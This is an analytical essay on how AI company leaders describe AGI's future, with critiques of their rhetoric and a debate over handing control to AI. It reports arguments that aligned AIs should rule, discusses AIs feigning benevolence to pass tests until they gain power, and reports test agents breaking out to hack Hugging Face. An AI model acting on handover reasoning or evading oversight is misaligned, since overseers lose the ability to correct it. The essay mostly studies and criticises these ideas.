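Altman's 2024 essay already described a personal version of this future. The blog post *Sam Altman’s The Intelligence Age* (2024) quotes its promise of "a personal AI team, full of virtual experts in different areas". But in a passage that the Japanese page *Sam Atlman の予測(2024-09-23)* (2024) reproduces, Altman warns that without enough chips and energy, AI will be "a very limited resource that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich. So the fair outcome depends on building many data centres, which OpenAI also needs for its business.

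Zuckerberg presents personal AI as an alternative to what other companies want. He writes that some people in the industry think superintelligence should be "directed centrally" towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on a "dole". He doesn't name them, and nobody in the other documents argues for this. Amodei does expect that AI will eventually become so cheap and capable that today's economy stops making sense, and says a universal basic income would probably be a small part of the answer. He also describes a more speculative idea, an economy of AI systems that gives people resources based on judgments ultimately derived from human values. But he raises these as possibilities for a wider debate, and says that all of them have "tons of possible problems".

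Altman's principles present a similar choice, in which either "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" will hold power or people will hold it in a decentralised way. OpenAI wants the second. The Decoder, an AI news site, pointed out that Altman doesn't mention having many competing providers. If decentralisation means that everyone has access, a single company could serve the whole world and still call the result decentralised.

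The main weakness of the personal version is that one company could control everyone's AGI. If eight billion people each rented their own AGI from the same company, there would be eight billion assistants but only one model and one developer. The company could change how all the assistants behave in a single afternoon. OpenAI reserves something like this right. Altman writes that the company can imagine periods when it has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", meaning that it would give users less freedom to protect society.

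People would have more control if they could download the model's weights and run it themselves, because the company couldn't then alter their copy. Zuckerberg promises to put power "in people's hands" but adds that Meta must be careful about what it chooses to open source. That caution is reasonable, since a company can't recall a dangerous model after releasing its weights. But if Meta runs people's personal superintelligence on its own computers, it would still control it, roughly as it controls their social media accounts.

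Altman and Pachocki go further than the other documents in proposing an outside check. They want an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and make it possible to slow development so that safety work can catch up. Unlike Good's plan for the United Nations, their proposal leaves the machines with several companies.

All seven documents say that everyone, or nearly everyone, should benefit. Only Amodei goes into detail about how the benefits might reach poor countries, guessing that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could do so within five to ten years. The essay's "dream scenario" is 20 percent annual growth in the developing world, which Amodei thinks would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. Even at that rate, the region would only just reach that income in the tenth year, and only after adjusting for lower prices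 in Africa. An economy growing at 20 percent is 2.5 times as big after five years and 6.2 times as big after ten, but income per person would rise by less because the region's population is growing too. Chinese income per person is roughly eight times as high at market exchange rates, or five times as high after the price adjustment.

### What counts as intelligence?

The companies also choose their own definitions of AGI, and therefore decide when they will have succeeded. OpenAI defines it as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that no definition of this kind can be neutral. Intelligence, like health, is what philosophers call a thick concept, so calling behaviour intelligent both describes it and partly approves of it. A researcher who picks the tests for AGI is therefore also deciding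 which abilities are worth having, and companies then build towards those tests.

Very different machines would meet the definitions they compare. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar suggest checking whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, wanted a machine that could walk into an average American home and make coffee. A system that passes Suleyman's test might fail Wozniak's. Even *Levels of AGI*, a paper meant to provide a common vocabulary, leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, although testing whether a robot made coffee isn't obviously harder than testing whether an essay is good.

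Blili-Hamelin and colleagues relay the criticism that OpenAI's definition treats work outside the economy as less valuable. The definition doesn't necessarily imply this. A company could choose economic value because paid work is easier to measure, or because lost jobs are the effect that governments most need to prepare for. But an AI could qualify as AGI under this definition without being able to look after a frail parent, because families do much of that work unpaid.

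A definition of AGI can also reflect the interests of whoever pays for the research. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, had agreed to a financial benchmark for AGI of at least $100 billion in profits. A system that cured a disease without earning that much would not qualify. Amodei sets a scientific threshold based on Nobel Prize winners, and his essay's most confident forecasts are about biology. Zuckerberg gives no threshold and talks about creativity, relationships and being a better friend. "AI that benefits everyone" therefore means something different at each company, and each meaning suits what the company already does.

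### Four moves in two essays

Barkett compared "The Intelligence Age" with "Machines of Loving Grace" to study how this kind of writing persuades. The first is about a thousand words long and the second about ten thousand, and their writers run rival companies with different attitudes to risk. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how wording and structure build up a claim and of what the writer leaves out. Barkett identified four moves that both writers make.

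Barkett calls the first step *self-exemption*, in which the writer declines the role of prophet and then takes it on. Amodei gives four reasons for having said little about AI's benefits before his essay, including a dislike of leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts the defeat of most diseases and a doubled human lifespan. Altman does this in one sentence, conceding that the story won't be entirely positive but adding that "the upside is so tremendous" that we owe it to the future to manage the risks.

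*Teleological naturalisation* means presenting a series of human decisions as the natural course of history. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, then says that the path to the Intelligence Age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", as if that age were a place that already exists. He sums up decades of disputed and expensive research as "deep learning worked". Amodei writes that humanity was already heading for democracy and the rule of law, at least "as a statistical tendency", and that AI could get it there sooner.

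In a *qualified acknowledgement*, the writer admits a problem and dismisses it almost at once. Altman admits that jobs will change, then remarks that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do, such as the speed of experiments and a lack of data, and still predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. Barkett thinks such numbers make a guess look like the result of a calculation.

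Finally, Barkett finds *implicit indispensability* in both essays. Altman and Amodei don't mention revenue, investors or market share, but they describe a future that the world can't reach without companies like theirs. Their "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the people building AI. Barkett also observes that both essays describe the poor and the sick as people to help, never as people who might have a say in what gets built.

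Barkett's reading fits Altman's essay better than Amodei's. Barkett sensibly distinguishes self-exemption from ordinary hedging by asking whether a caveat narrows the claims that follow, and some of Amodei's caveats do. Amodei sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour democracy and peace as it should favour health, and calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". These caveats make the political forecast much weaker than the medical one. Barkett also quotes Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991", meaning a lasting victory for democracy like the one people expected when the Soviet Union fell. The phrase sounds like a prediction when Barkett quotes it, but in the essay it describes the best case of a plan that Amodei calls very difficult.

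Barkett also makes two smaller mistakes. He counts two mentions of Anthropic in the essay, but Amodei names the company at least four times. He also says that neither essay mentions the commercial side of AI development, but Amodei attributes that development to "powerful market forces". The same sentence does support Barkett on inevitability, since Amodei writes that the technology's basic development "seems inevitable" unless the risks derail everything.

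Barkett attributes the shared moves to the two companies' common position. Both are at the technical frontier, present themselves as careful, talk to governments, and say that the future of civilisation is at stake. No other company combined all of these, so Barkett had no comparison case and suggests looking at Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI next.

Zuckerberg's letter contains two of the four rhetorical moves. It recounts the march of history, starting with the time when 90 percent of people were farmers, and it qualifies its acknowledgement of risk, with "novel safety concerns" in one sentence and "Still, we believe" two sentences later. But Zuckerberg never disclaims the role of prophet, and he states Meta's importance openly. He names the company repeatedly, says that it has the money and the expertise, and mentions its glasses. So the first two moves seem to be common, while the other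 two may belong to companies that want to look like public institutions. One short letter can't establish that. A better comparison would include enthusiasts who don't run a company, because if they write the same way, a company's position isn't the explanation.

Close reading can't show what readers thought of the essays, so Barkett treats them as examples of a vanguard vision and describes the imaginary as still forming.

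### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves is more hostile and describes talk of AGI as "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but this promise is nearly impossible to check in the present, so the excitement and investment can continue. The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain deep hype. Four concern AGI itself (what it is, what it will do, when it will come and how it will make money), and the other five concern its effects on governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics.

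Saying that AGI is near is supposed to hurry investors and keep regulators out of the way, while saying that it is also far off means nobody has to answer for a promise that hasn't come true yet. A company that warns of disaster can also present itself as the responsible one. Belsunces Gonçalves points to Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers an identity and payment system for a world full of AI, so Altman has a stake in both AI and a proposed solution to the problems it creates.

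The claim that hype about AGI brings in money is the most important one, and the weakest. As evidence, Belsunces Gonçalves notes that Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and that OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion. The 2025 round was the largest ever for a private technology start-up, even though AGI had no agreed definition. But OpenAI also had ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using by 2025, and investors may have been buying a share of that. To separate the effect of the hype from that of the product, someone would have to compare companies with similar products and revenue, some of which promise AGI and some of which don't. Belsunces Gonçalves calls the paper theoretical and doesn't attempt such a test.

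Some of the promises can be checked on a known date or against a known standard. Altman predicted in June 2025 that systems capable of "novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems. The argument that the promises can't be checked is stronger for the larger ones, such as universal prosperity, which have neither a date nor a standard.

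The paper also misdates the open letter that called for a pause in training the largest AI models. It places the letter six days after Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, but the letter came out about eight weeks before. The error matters a little because the paper presents the testimony and the letter as one burst of publicity. The paper's political label is also too broad. It groups Altman with Yudkowsky and the researcher Ben Goertzel in what it calls a cyberlibertarian and longtermist programme, but Yudkowsky wants to shut AGI development down and Goertzel opposes regulating it, so they can hardly share a programme on AI policy.

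### Are the essays just pitches?

A simpler explanation for all this writing is that AI companies need huge sums of money and friendly governments, and a chief executive who describes a glorious and inevitable future helps to get both. Barkett writes that the talk of inevitability supports the company's valuation while the humanitarian language reduces the risk of regulation. Some journalists have reached the same view. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complains that many of Altman's statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than thoughtful remarks about the future.

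The documents contain a good deal of evidence for this. Altman uses the principles to defend spending that "look[s] weird", such as buying enormous amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue, and puts it down to a belief in universal prosperity. When OpenAI finished reorganising its ownership, Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, repeated the mission in the same announcement that valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion. Bret Taylor chairs OpenAI's board. Zuckerberg published his letter on the day of Meta's quarterly results, and the shares soared, as Gerut (2025), in *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg laid out his AI vision that outperformed Q2 expectations*, reported. (The results beat expectations, so the letter may have had nothing to do with it.)

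Economists use "signal" for an action that is hard to fake because a strong company can afford it and a weak one can't. Publishing an essay costs little, so even a company with no prospects could do it. Building data centres is a much better signal, and the essays may serve mainly to explain to investors why there would be demand for so many of them.

Barkett replies that this account is true but incomplete, because it takes the companies' interests as given when the essays help to create them. A chief executive who writes about the fate of civilisation helps to invent the role of "authorised steward" of the future, and then has an interest in defending it. Barkett adds that rivals have every reason to sound different, so the similarity between the two essays suggests a cause deeper than strategy.

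Neither part of this reply refutes the simpler explanation. An essay can both raise money and create a new kind of authority. To show that the essays did create one, Barkett would need evidence that officials or the public began to treat chief executives as stewards because of what they wrote, and the study includes no evidence about readers. Barkett also concedes that rivals in a new industry can gain by telling the same story. Two companies that court the same investors and governments would be expected to write similar essays, so in this case explaining the likeness by their shared position is almost the same as explaining it by their shared incentives.

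Barkett also thinks the answer matters for regulation. If the vision were only a communication strategy, disclosure rules might be enough, but if it creates the companies' authority, governments need forums where companies have to argue openly as commercial parties. This seems to overestimate disclosure. A company with a strong financial reason to exaggerate will keep exaggerating after disclosing that reason, and the forums would be useful in either case.

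Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky wrote about intelligence explosions decades before there was a market for the idea, so the companies didn't invent the vision to raise money. They may have kept its abundance and speed but replaced the single machine with something they can sell to each customer. Private emails, or drafts from before and after funding rounds, would show how far the companies' writers believe in the vision.

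OpenAI (2026) begins its June public policy agenda with Altman's principles and states that they guide how it engages in public policy as well as how it builds AI.

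## Who is supposed to be in control once such an AI exists?

The AI companies' published plans keep humans in charge. In the autumn of 2026, people inside and around the companies argued publicly about whether humans could and should stay in charge once an AI made better decisions than any person.

Proposals for a single benevolent AI differ on whether people stay in control. In some, people can always overrule the AI, retrain it or switch it off, and it doesn't resist. Researchers call such an AI corrigible. In others, people come to trust the AI and hand it the final say. Good wanted a docile machine, but Vinge doubted that a machine so much cleverer than its owners would stay docile. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition was closer to a handover, since the AI would act on wishes that people didn't yet know they had.

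How well a correctable AI behaves depends on the people who can correct it. If they are a small group, an extremely capable system will carry out that group's wishes, and everyone else will have to live with the results. Trusting the AI to act on its own judgment removes this danger, but that trust may be misplaced, and people may not be able to withdraw it.

### The case for handover

The best-known defence of handing control to AI is "Against Against Handover", an October 2026 essay by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander separates two ideas that critics tend to confuse (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). *Successionism* holds that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at great cost to humans, and Alexander thinks almost everyone who works on AI safety rejects it. *Handoverism*, which he finds plausible, holds that people should still put human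 interests first, but that putting aligned AIs in control may be the best way to serve those interests.

Alexander describes five versions of a handover, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The names suggest very different amounts of power. Kemalism was the founding ideology of the Turkish republic, and the army, its self-appointed guardian, removed elected governments several times. A Kemalist AI would presumably let people govern themselves until they crossed certain lines. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud, so a Night Watchman AI would leave most of life alone. As president, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would hold an office that other people can define and limit. A parliament needs several members, so that version isn't strictly a single AI.

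The fifth version is the strongest form of the single-AI picture. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes Alexander as saying that if people built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, it should choose its own direction and humanity's. People could, he says, ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The argument depends almost entirely on the condition that the AI is known to be fully aligned. Few people would object to rule by a being that was certainly wise and kind, except those who think that people should govern themselves even if they do it worse.

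The practical argument for letting an AI decide starts with smaller decisions. *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios (Mills, 2026), describes the thinking of Amodei and others. They reason that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational and perhaps unethical, because people die from worse human decisions. Proponents argue similarly that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all.

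Cars are a good example because the evidence can be very clear. In the United States, a little more than one person dies for every 100 million miles people drive. If a fleet of self-driving cars covered about 250 million miles without a death, a statistician could say with 95 percent confidence that the cars were safer than human drivers. Everyone agrees that fewer deaths is better, the cars make the same kind of trip millions of times, and a regulator can take them off the road if something goes wrong.

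Hardly any of this applies to governing. People disagree about what a good tax system or a just war would be, so no count of successes could settle whether an AI was better at deciding such things. A country also can't make the same decision a million times to build up a track record. A self-driving car takes over only the driving, while the passenger still chooses the destination. The most ambitious kind of handover would also let the AI choose the country's goals, and the safety record of cars is no evidence of how well it would choose them.

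The argument that handing control to an AI would save lives is strongest in medicine, but people can take a drug that an AI designed without letting the AI run the health ministry. Altman, who objects to such a handover, overlooks this too. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), he said that if curing cancer means losing "all agency and control and voice in the future", it is "a terrible sales pitch". It would be, but nobody has shown that a cure requires that loss.

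Other people accept a handover because they see no way to avoid one. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that nobody could stop superintelligence now, and that rule by an AI, though not a preferred outcome, was still much better than everyone dying. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reluctantly reaches a similar conclusion in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), arguing that every alternative is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. This argument assumes that somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone else does and that people couldn't keep control of it afterwards, but it doesn't assume that the AI would govern well.

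*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, disputes part of that premise. The nonprofit also produced *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which the race to superintelligence goes badly. The newer text recommends, rather than predicts, a "Plan A" in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready. Teslo regards *AI 2040* as the most concrete account yet of a handover. The group with what may be the most detailed plan for a handover therefore wants a ten-year delay first, which suggests that it would not trust today's models with control.

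Fiction has made the idea easier to like. Parekh describes a survey of what the founders of AI companies have said about a good future, including whether they mention Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. In those books, benevolent AIs called Minds run a civilisation without scarcity, and humans live very well under their care. Amodei once named the Culture as the closest picture of a good future, and Elon Musk has called the novels the best picture of a future with AI. Banks could make the Minds benevolent by writing that they were, but an engineer has to find out whether a real AI is benevolent.

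### The case against

In "Handing over humanity", published on 11 November 2026, the scientist and writer Teslo objects that even the good outcome leaves people as "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation that others steer. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also finds no satisfying account of how people would still be useful to one another once AI did all the work.

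Defenders of handover could answer that people might consent to it in a referendum, and that many already live under governments they never chose. The first answer is better, but a vote to give up voting would also bind people not yet born, who would have no later election in which to disagree.

Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of people who work on AI safety outside the labs accept the view in some form, and that the share is larger among people in core roles inside the labs. These figures come from conversations, so they are a rough guess, and surveys of the public cover a different group. She is more convincing when she argues that the belief is sincere and not "marketing hype". Telling customers that they will lose control would be a strange way to sell software, and Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by such talk because they fear it feeds a public backlash.

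In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, said that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes more and more control of companies and governing bodies. Ball calls this view "the silent consensus", which is also the title of an essay Ball published on OpenAI's website. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball argued that people share the view because they feel "that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good.

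If Ball is right, the consensus is more like an expectation and isn't a sociotechnical imaginary, which is by definition a vision of a *desirable* future. Expecting something can help bring it about. People who believe that AI will end up running institutions have little reason to design institutions in which it wouldn't. Ball made a similar point at Harvard, where he complained that the industry has no "positive vision for our institutional future".

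Ball's evidence against inevitability is weaker. He said that if someone had described today's AI to believers in the consensus five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more joblessness than there is. That is a guess about what people would have said, and slow change so far is weak evidence about what a much stronger AI would do. To his credit, Ball named something observable that would prove him wrong. He said that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human-run companies, many basic principles of liberalism "may well have to go out the window".

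In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), the writer Jack Despain Zhou objects to the very idea of a benevolent ruler. Zhou argues that perfect alignment is impossible because no complex mind is perfectly aligned even with itself. Every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills, so nobody has a single will that an AI could extract and carry out. Zhou adds that conflict between these wills is often productive, and that a permanent peace would require permanent losers, who would be right to resist.

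The impossibility of perfect alignment doesn't settle much, because human governments aren't perfectly aligned with their citizens either. Zhou's argument about permanence is stronger. Voters who lose an election can win the next one, which is why most of them accept the result. An all-powerful AI that got one group's interests slightly wrong might go on getting them wrong forever.

Zhou also describes an effect of current AI. He hears one model's style in conference talks, emails and YouTube videos, where he used to hear many different styles. Millions of people who use the same model can become more alike without anyone handing over control. If they also take its advice on how to vote, the model has some influence over government even though people still hold every office.

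Executives at rival companies have made shorter statements. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to Mills, he was commenting on Anthropic's solution of a famous mathematical problem. Wang did not name any decision that Meta would keep away from its own AI, and this omission soon became part of a quarrel.

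### The dispute over Anthropic

On 25 November 2026, a week after Anthropic's stock market debut, Mills reported that leading AI executives were objecting to an idea widespread among Anthropic's staff, that people should let a superintelligent AI make some decisions for them. People familiar with internal discussions told Mills that a consensus had developed "among some employees" that people will, and in many cases should, hand over authority. That wording is hard to weigh because it could describe most of the company or only a few people.

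Litigation brought to light an old slide that described the better world Anthropic hoped to bring about as "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills calls it a product vision slide. Mowshowitz traces it to a 2023 presentation on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models, and doubts that the slide had full corporate approval. A three-year-old slide is weak evidence of what a company plans. The phrase is also contradictory about who is in charge, since a god that rules has the final say but a god in a box is under somebody's control.

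Mills also collected Amodei's own remarks:

- In February 2026 he said in an interview with *The New York Times* that where lives and safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI.
- The same month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
- In November 2024 he said that AIs would become "the leaders" and order humans around.
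- In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" he imagined an economy in which AIs decide what to reward in people.

Some of these remarks sound worse out of context. The 2024 remark was about research labs, where Amodei expected AIs to replace the professor who supervises graduate students. The Straits Times quotes it without that detail, so it reads like a forecast about government. Amodei offered the AI-run economy as one speculative possibility among several. Mills also includes his view that people will often want "to stay in charge", even if that leads to worse decisions. That view is a direct rejection of the argument from self-driving cars as a general rule.

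An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In a long post on X the same day, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, and said that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he compared the question with old arguments for autocracy, and said that even if a central authority decided faster, that wouldn't justify giving up self-government.

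In *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will' to AI*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei as calling the handover of governance to AI "a terrible idea". Amodei's view is "mixed" on letting AI do particular jobs from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also accepted that companies might have to slow or stop some uses of AI to give people time to adapt to job losses.

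Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", at a conference earlier that month. Amodei pointed to the similarity. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his complaint that unnamed rivals use slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without "actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans. The complaint is fair, since all these companies sell agents that do increasingly long tasks without supervision, but it also applies to Anthropic.

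Not everyone believed the disavowal. The Straits Times noted that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks. According to Castro, the earlier essays and interviews he did cite were ones in which he had argued for democratic oversight. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders of Anthropic have been much more explicit. One of them is probably Tom Brown, a co-founder who, according to Parekh, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". Mowshowitz, however, finds the post consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. He adds that Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has also rejected the silent consensus.

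Amodei's reported remarks indicate that he favours handing some kinds of decision to AI, including ones on which lives depend, but he has said that he opposes handing over government. This is a narrower conclusion than either side wants. The public evidence about what his employees want consists of anonymous sources and one old slide. Axios stands by its report.

The line between doing a task and governing isn't always clear. AI research is a task, but an AI that designs its successors strongly influences what the world's most powerful systems will be like. Amodei wrote that it wouldn't be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, and that "we may want limits", but he didn't say where the limits should be. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that each version of Claude speeds up the development of the next, and that Claude wrote over 90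 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September. Employees still direct that work, but the company could automate nearly all of it without anyone ever deciding to hand it over.

### The rules for the models

Anthropic's main rules for Claude, and the reasons for them, are in a document it calls a constitution. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should accept human correction for now. It may refuse a task and say why, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage work or escape to avoid correction, even if it is convinced that it is right. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model might have bad values without knowing it. If such a model resisted correction only when it felt sure it was right, it would still resist when people most needed to correct it.

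The constitution limits this priority to the current period of AI development. Anthropic expects to give its models more autonomy as trust in them grows, but it considers it a much bigger step to give an AI high-stakes power that nobody could take back, and calls for extreme caution there. The document postpones the question of whether people will always have the final say. This is compatible with both Amodei's disavowal and the view that Mills attributes to some of his staff.

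OpenAI's Model Spec is a longer rulebook, built around whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. In the versions from late 2025, OpenAI wrote that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped, and barred models from pursuing goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown. OpenAI updated the document in the autumn of 2026, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #193*. Anthropic, by contrast, wants Claude to have good values and to accept correction anyway, so one could imagine trusting it with more control later. A model with no aims beyond its instructions would be a strange choice to put in charge, because it would still need someone to instruct it.

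Written rules also don't guarantee that an AI will rule benevolently. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke out of a test and hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, exposing its internal infrastructure.

### How would anyone know that an AI is benevolent?

Handing control to a benevolent AI depends on people being able to tell it from one that only seems benevolent, and Teslo doubts they could. People could test the AI, but the more bad AIs would also pass the test, the less a pass tells them.

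The table shows how likely an AI that has passed the test is to be benevolent, assuming that every benevolent AI passes. It uses two starting chances that an AI is benevolent. One is 10 percent, which the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein used as the chance that a new AGI shares humanity's values when they modelled a contest between AGIs. The other is much more hopeful.

| Share of the other AIs that also pass | Benevolent, if the starting chance is 10% | Benevolent, if the starting chance is 50% |
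|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 67% |
| 10% | 53% | 91% |
| 1% | 92% | 99% |

If half of bad AIs can pass a test for benevolence, an AI that had a 10 percent chance of being benevolent beforehand has only an 18 percent chance after passing. The test has to catch nearly all bad AIs to be much use, and nobody knows how to measure whether it does. Researchers can train a model to have bad aims and see whether their tests catch it, but they can only do this with models they are able to build. The AI in question would be smarter than the people testing it, and if it had bad aims, it would have every reason to pass.

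A long record of good advice would be some evidence that an AI is benevolent, but weaker evidence than a self-driving car's record is of its safety. Unlike a car, an AI that wanted power would have a reason to behave well until it had power, so its record up to then would look the same as a benevolent AI's. Good answers from many copies of one model also aren't independent evidence, because the copies share the same faults. Looking inside the model is more promising because it doesn't rely on what the AI chooses to do, but researchers would have to understand a mind much more capable than their own.

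Even a perfect test would have to measure benevolence by somebody's standard. Alexander's condition is that people determine the AI's alignment to "our own satisfaction", so it matters who "we" are. If a company's staff ran the test, the AI would only have to meet their standard.

### Could people take it back?

How sure people need to be that an AI is benevolent before handing it control depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If *p* is the chance that the AI is benevolent, a handover is worth it on average when *p* × gain is greater than (1 − *p*) × loss. If people could reverse a bad handover after a year, and the harm done in that year about equaled the gain from a good handover, they would need to be more than 50 percent sure. If they could never reverse it, and the loss was 100 times the gain, they would need to be more than 99 percent sure. If they started out 10 percent sure,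 reaching that level would take a test that fewer than one in 900 bad AIs could pass.

This seems to favour a trial period, and the more limited of Alexander's five versions may amount to one. But people can end a trial only if the AI lets them, so a reversible handover has to keep the AI correctable, which a full handover does not. A constitution could let voters dismiss President Claude, but if Claude disagreed, someone would have to enforce the dismissal, and there might be nobody able to do so if Claude ran the army and the electricity grid.

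To stay in control, people also need to remember how to do the work the AI does. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within "five or 10 or 20 years" nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. This could happen without an AI seizing power. After twenty years of AI-run banking, a parliament could still have the legal right to take back the banks but find no one who knew how to run them.

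Competition makes reversal even harder. A company that took decisions back from its AI could lose business to one that hadn't, and governments might have the same worry about rival states. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, says organisations tend to give more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goal. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, proposes that people stay in control by using aligned AIs to monitor other AIs and stay ahead of them. Mowshowitz says this plan would need a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

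Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, makes the more modest proposal that AI companies report to the government how far they have automated the relevant parts of their work. These reports wouldn't stop a handover, but without them one could be well under way inside a company before outsiders had a chance to object.

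## Who is supposed to build it, and under what rules?

If people can't be sure of taking power back from an AI, a lot depends on who builds it. Many proposals for governing AGI rest on the same argument about the first builder:

1. One project will get so far ahead that no rival can catch up (Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage).
2. That project's AI will pursue whatever aims its builder gave it, on purpose or by mistake.
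3. So the first builder's values and competence will settle the future for everybody.
4. So AI policy should mostly be about who gets there first.

People who accept this argument disagree about what to do. Some want a trustworthy company to win the race, some want governments to replace the race with one joint project, and some want to stop everyone from building AGI, at least for now.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes such a future in *AGI and World Government*. If AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI "determines what happens next for the world". It could hand power back, for example by publishing its models or giving them to political leaders, but that would be up to the project.

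The argument depends on the first project gaining a lasting lead. If a second project builds an AI about as good six months later, and neither can stop the other, being first will matter about as much as it did for de Havilland, which put the first jet airliner into service in 1952 and soon lost the market to Boeing. Governments could then regulate AI developers as they regulate aircraft makers, without deciding which of them should be first.

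| Who builds it | Rules this requires | Who could break them |
|---|---|---|
| A company that people trust | Licences, safety tests, outside inspections | The company, or an unlicensed rival |
| One national project | A legal monopoly on the largest training runs, very strong security | The government that runs it |
| An international project | The same monopoly by treaty, shared control of data centres and model weights | The strongest member, or a country that stays out |
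| Nobody, for now | A ban above a set amount of computing power, chip tracking, limits on research | Any state or company that trains in secret |

### A trustworthy company

OpenAI began as an attempt to make sure the right people built AGI first. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives* includes the message, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

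A month later Altman proposed that five people govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would use the technology "for the good of the world" and decide what that meant where it wasn't obvious. In the same email Altman gave the goal as individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future", so he wanted to spread AI's power widely while having five people from the technology industry choose how.

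OpenAI's founders feared their rival DeepMind, Google's AI lab. In February 2016 Musk attributed to it a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", but the emails contain nothing from DeepMind's staff to support that description. A month later Greg Brockman, another founder, argued in a draft reply to a *Wired* fact-checker that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. The founders held this many-AIs picture while trying to build the first AGI themselves.

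In 2017 OpenAI's leaders worked out that AGI would cost billions of dollars. They and Musk agreed to set up a for-profit company, then fought over who would control it. OpenAI (2024) published their emails to rebut the claims in Musk's lawsuit. On 20 September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was partly to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, might create one. They saw no sense in setting up a company where Musk could do the same.

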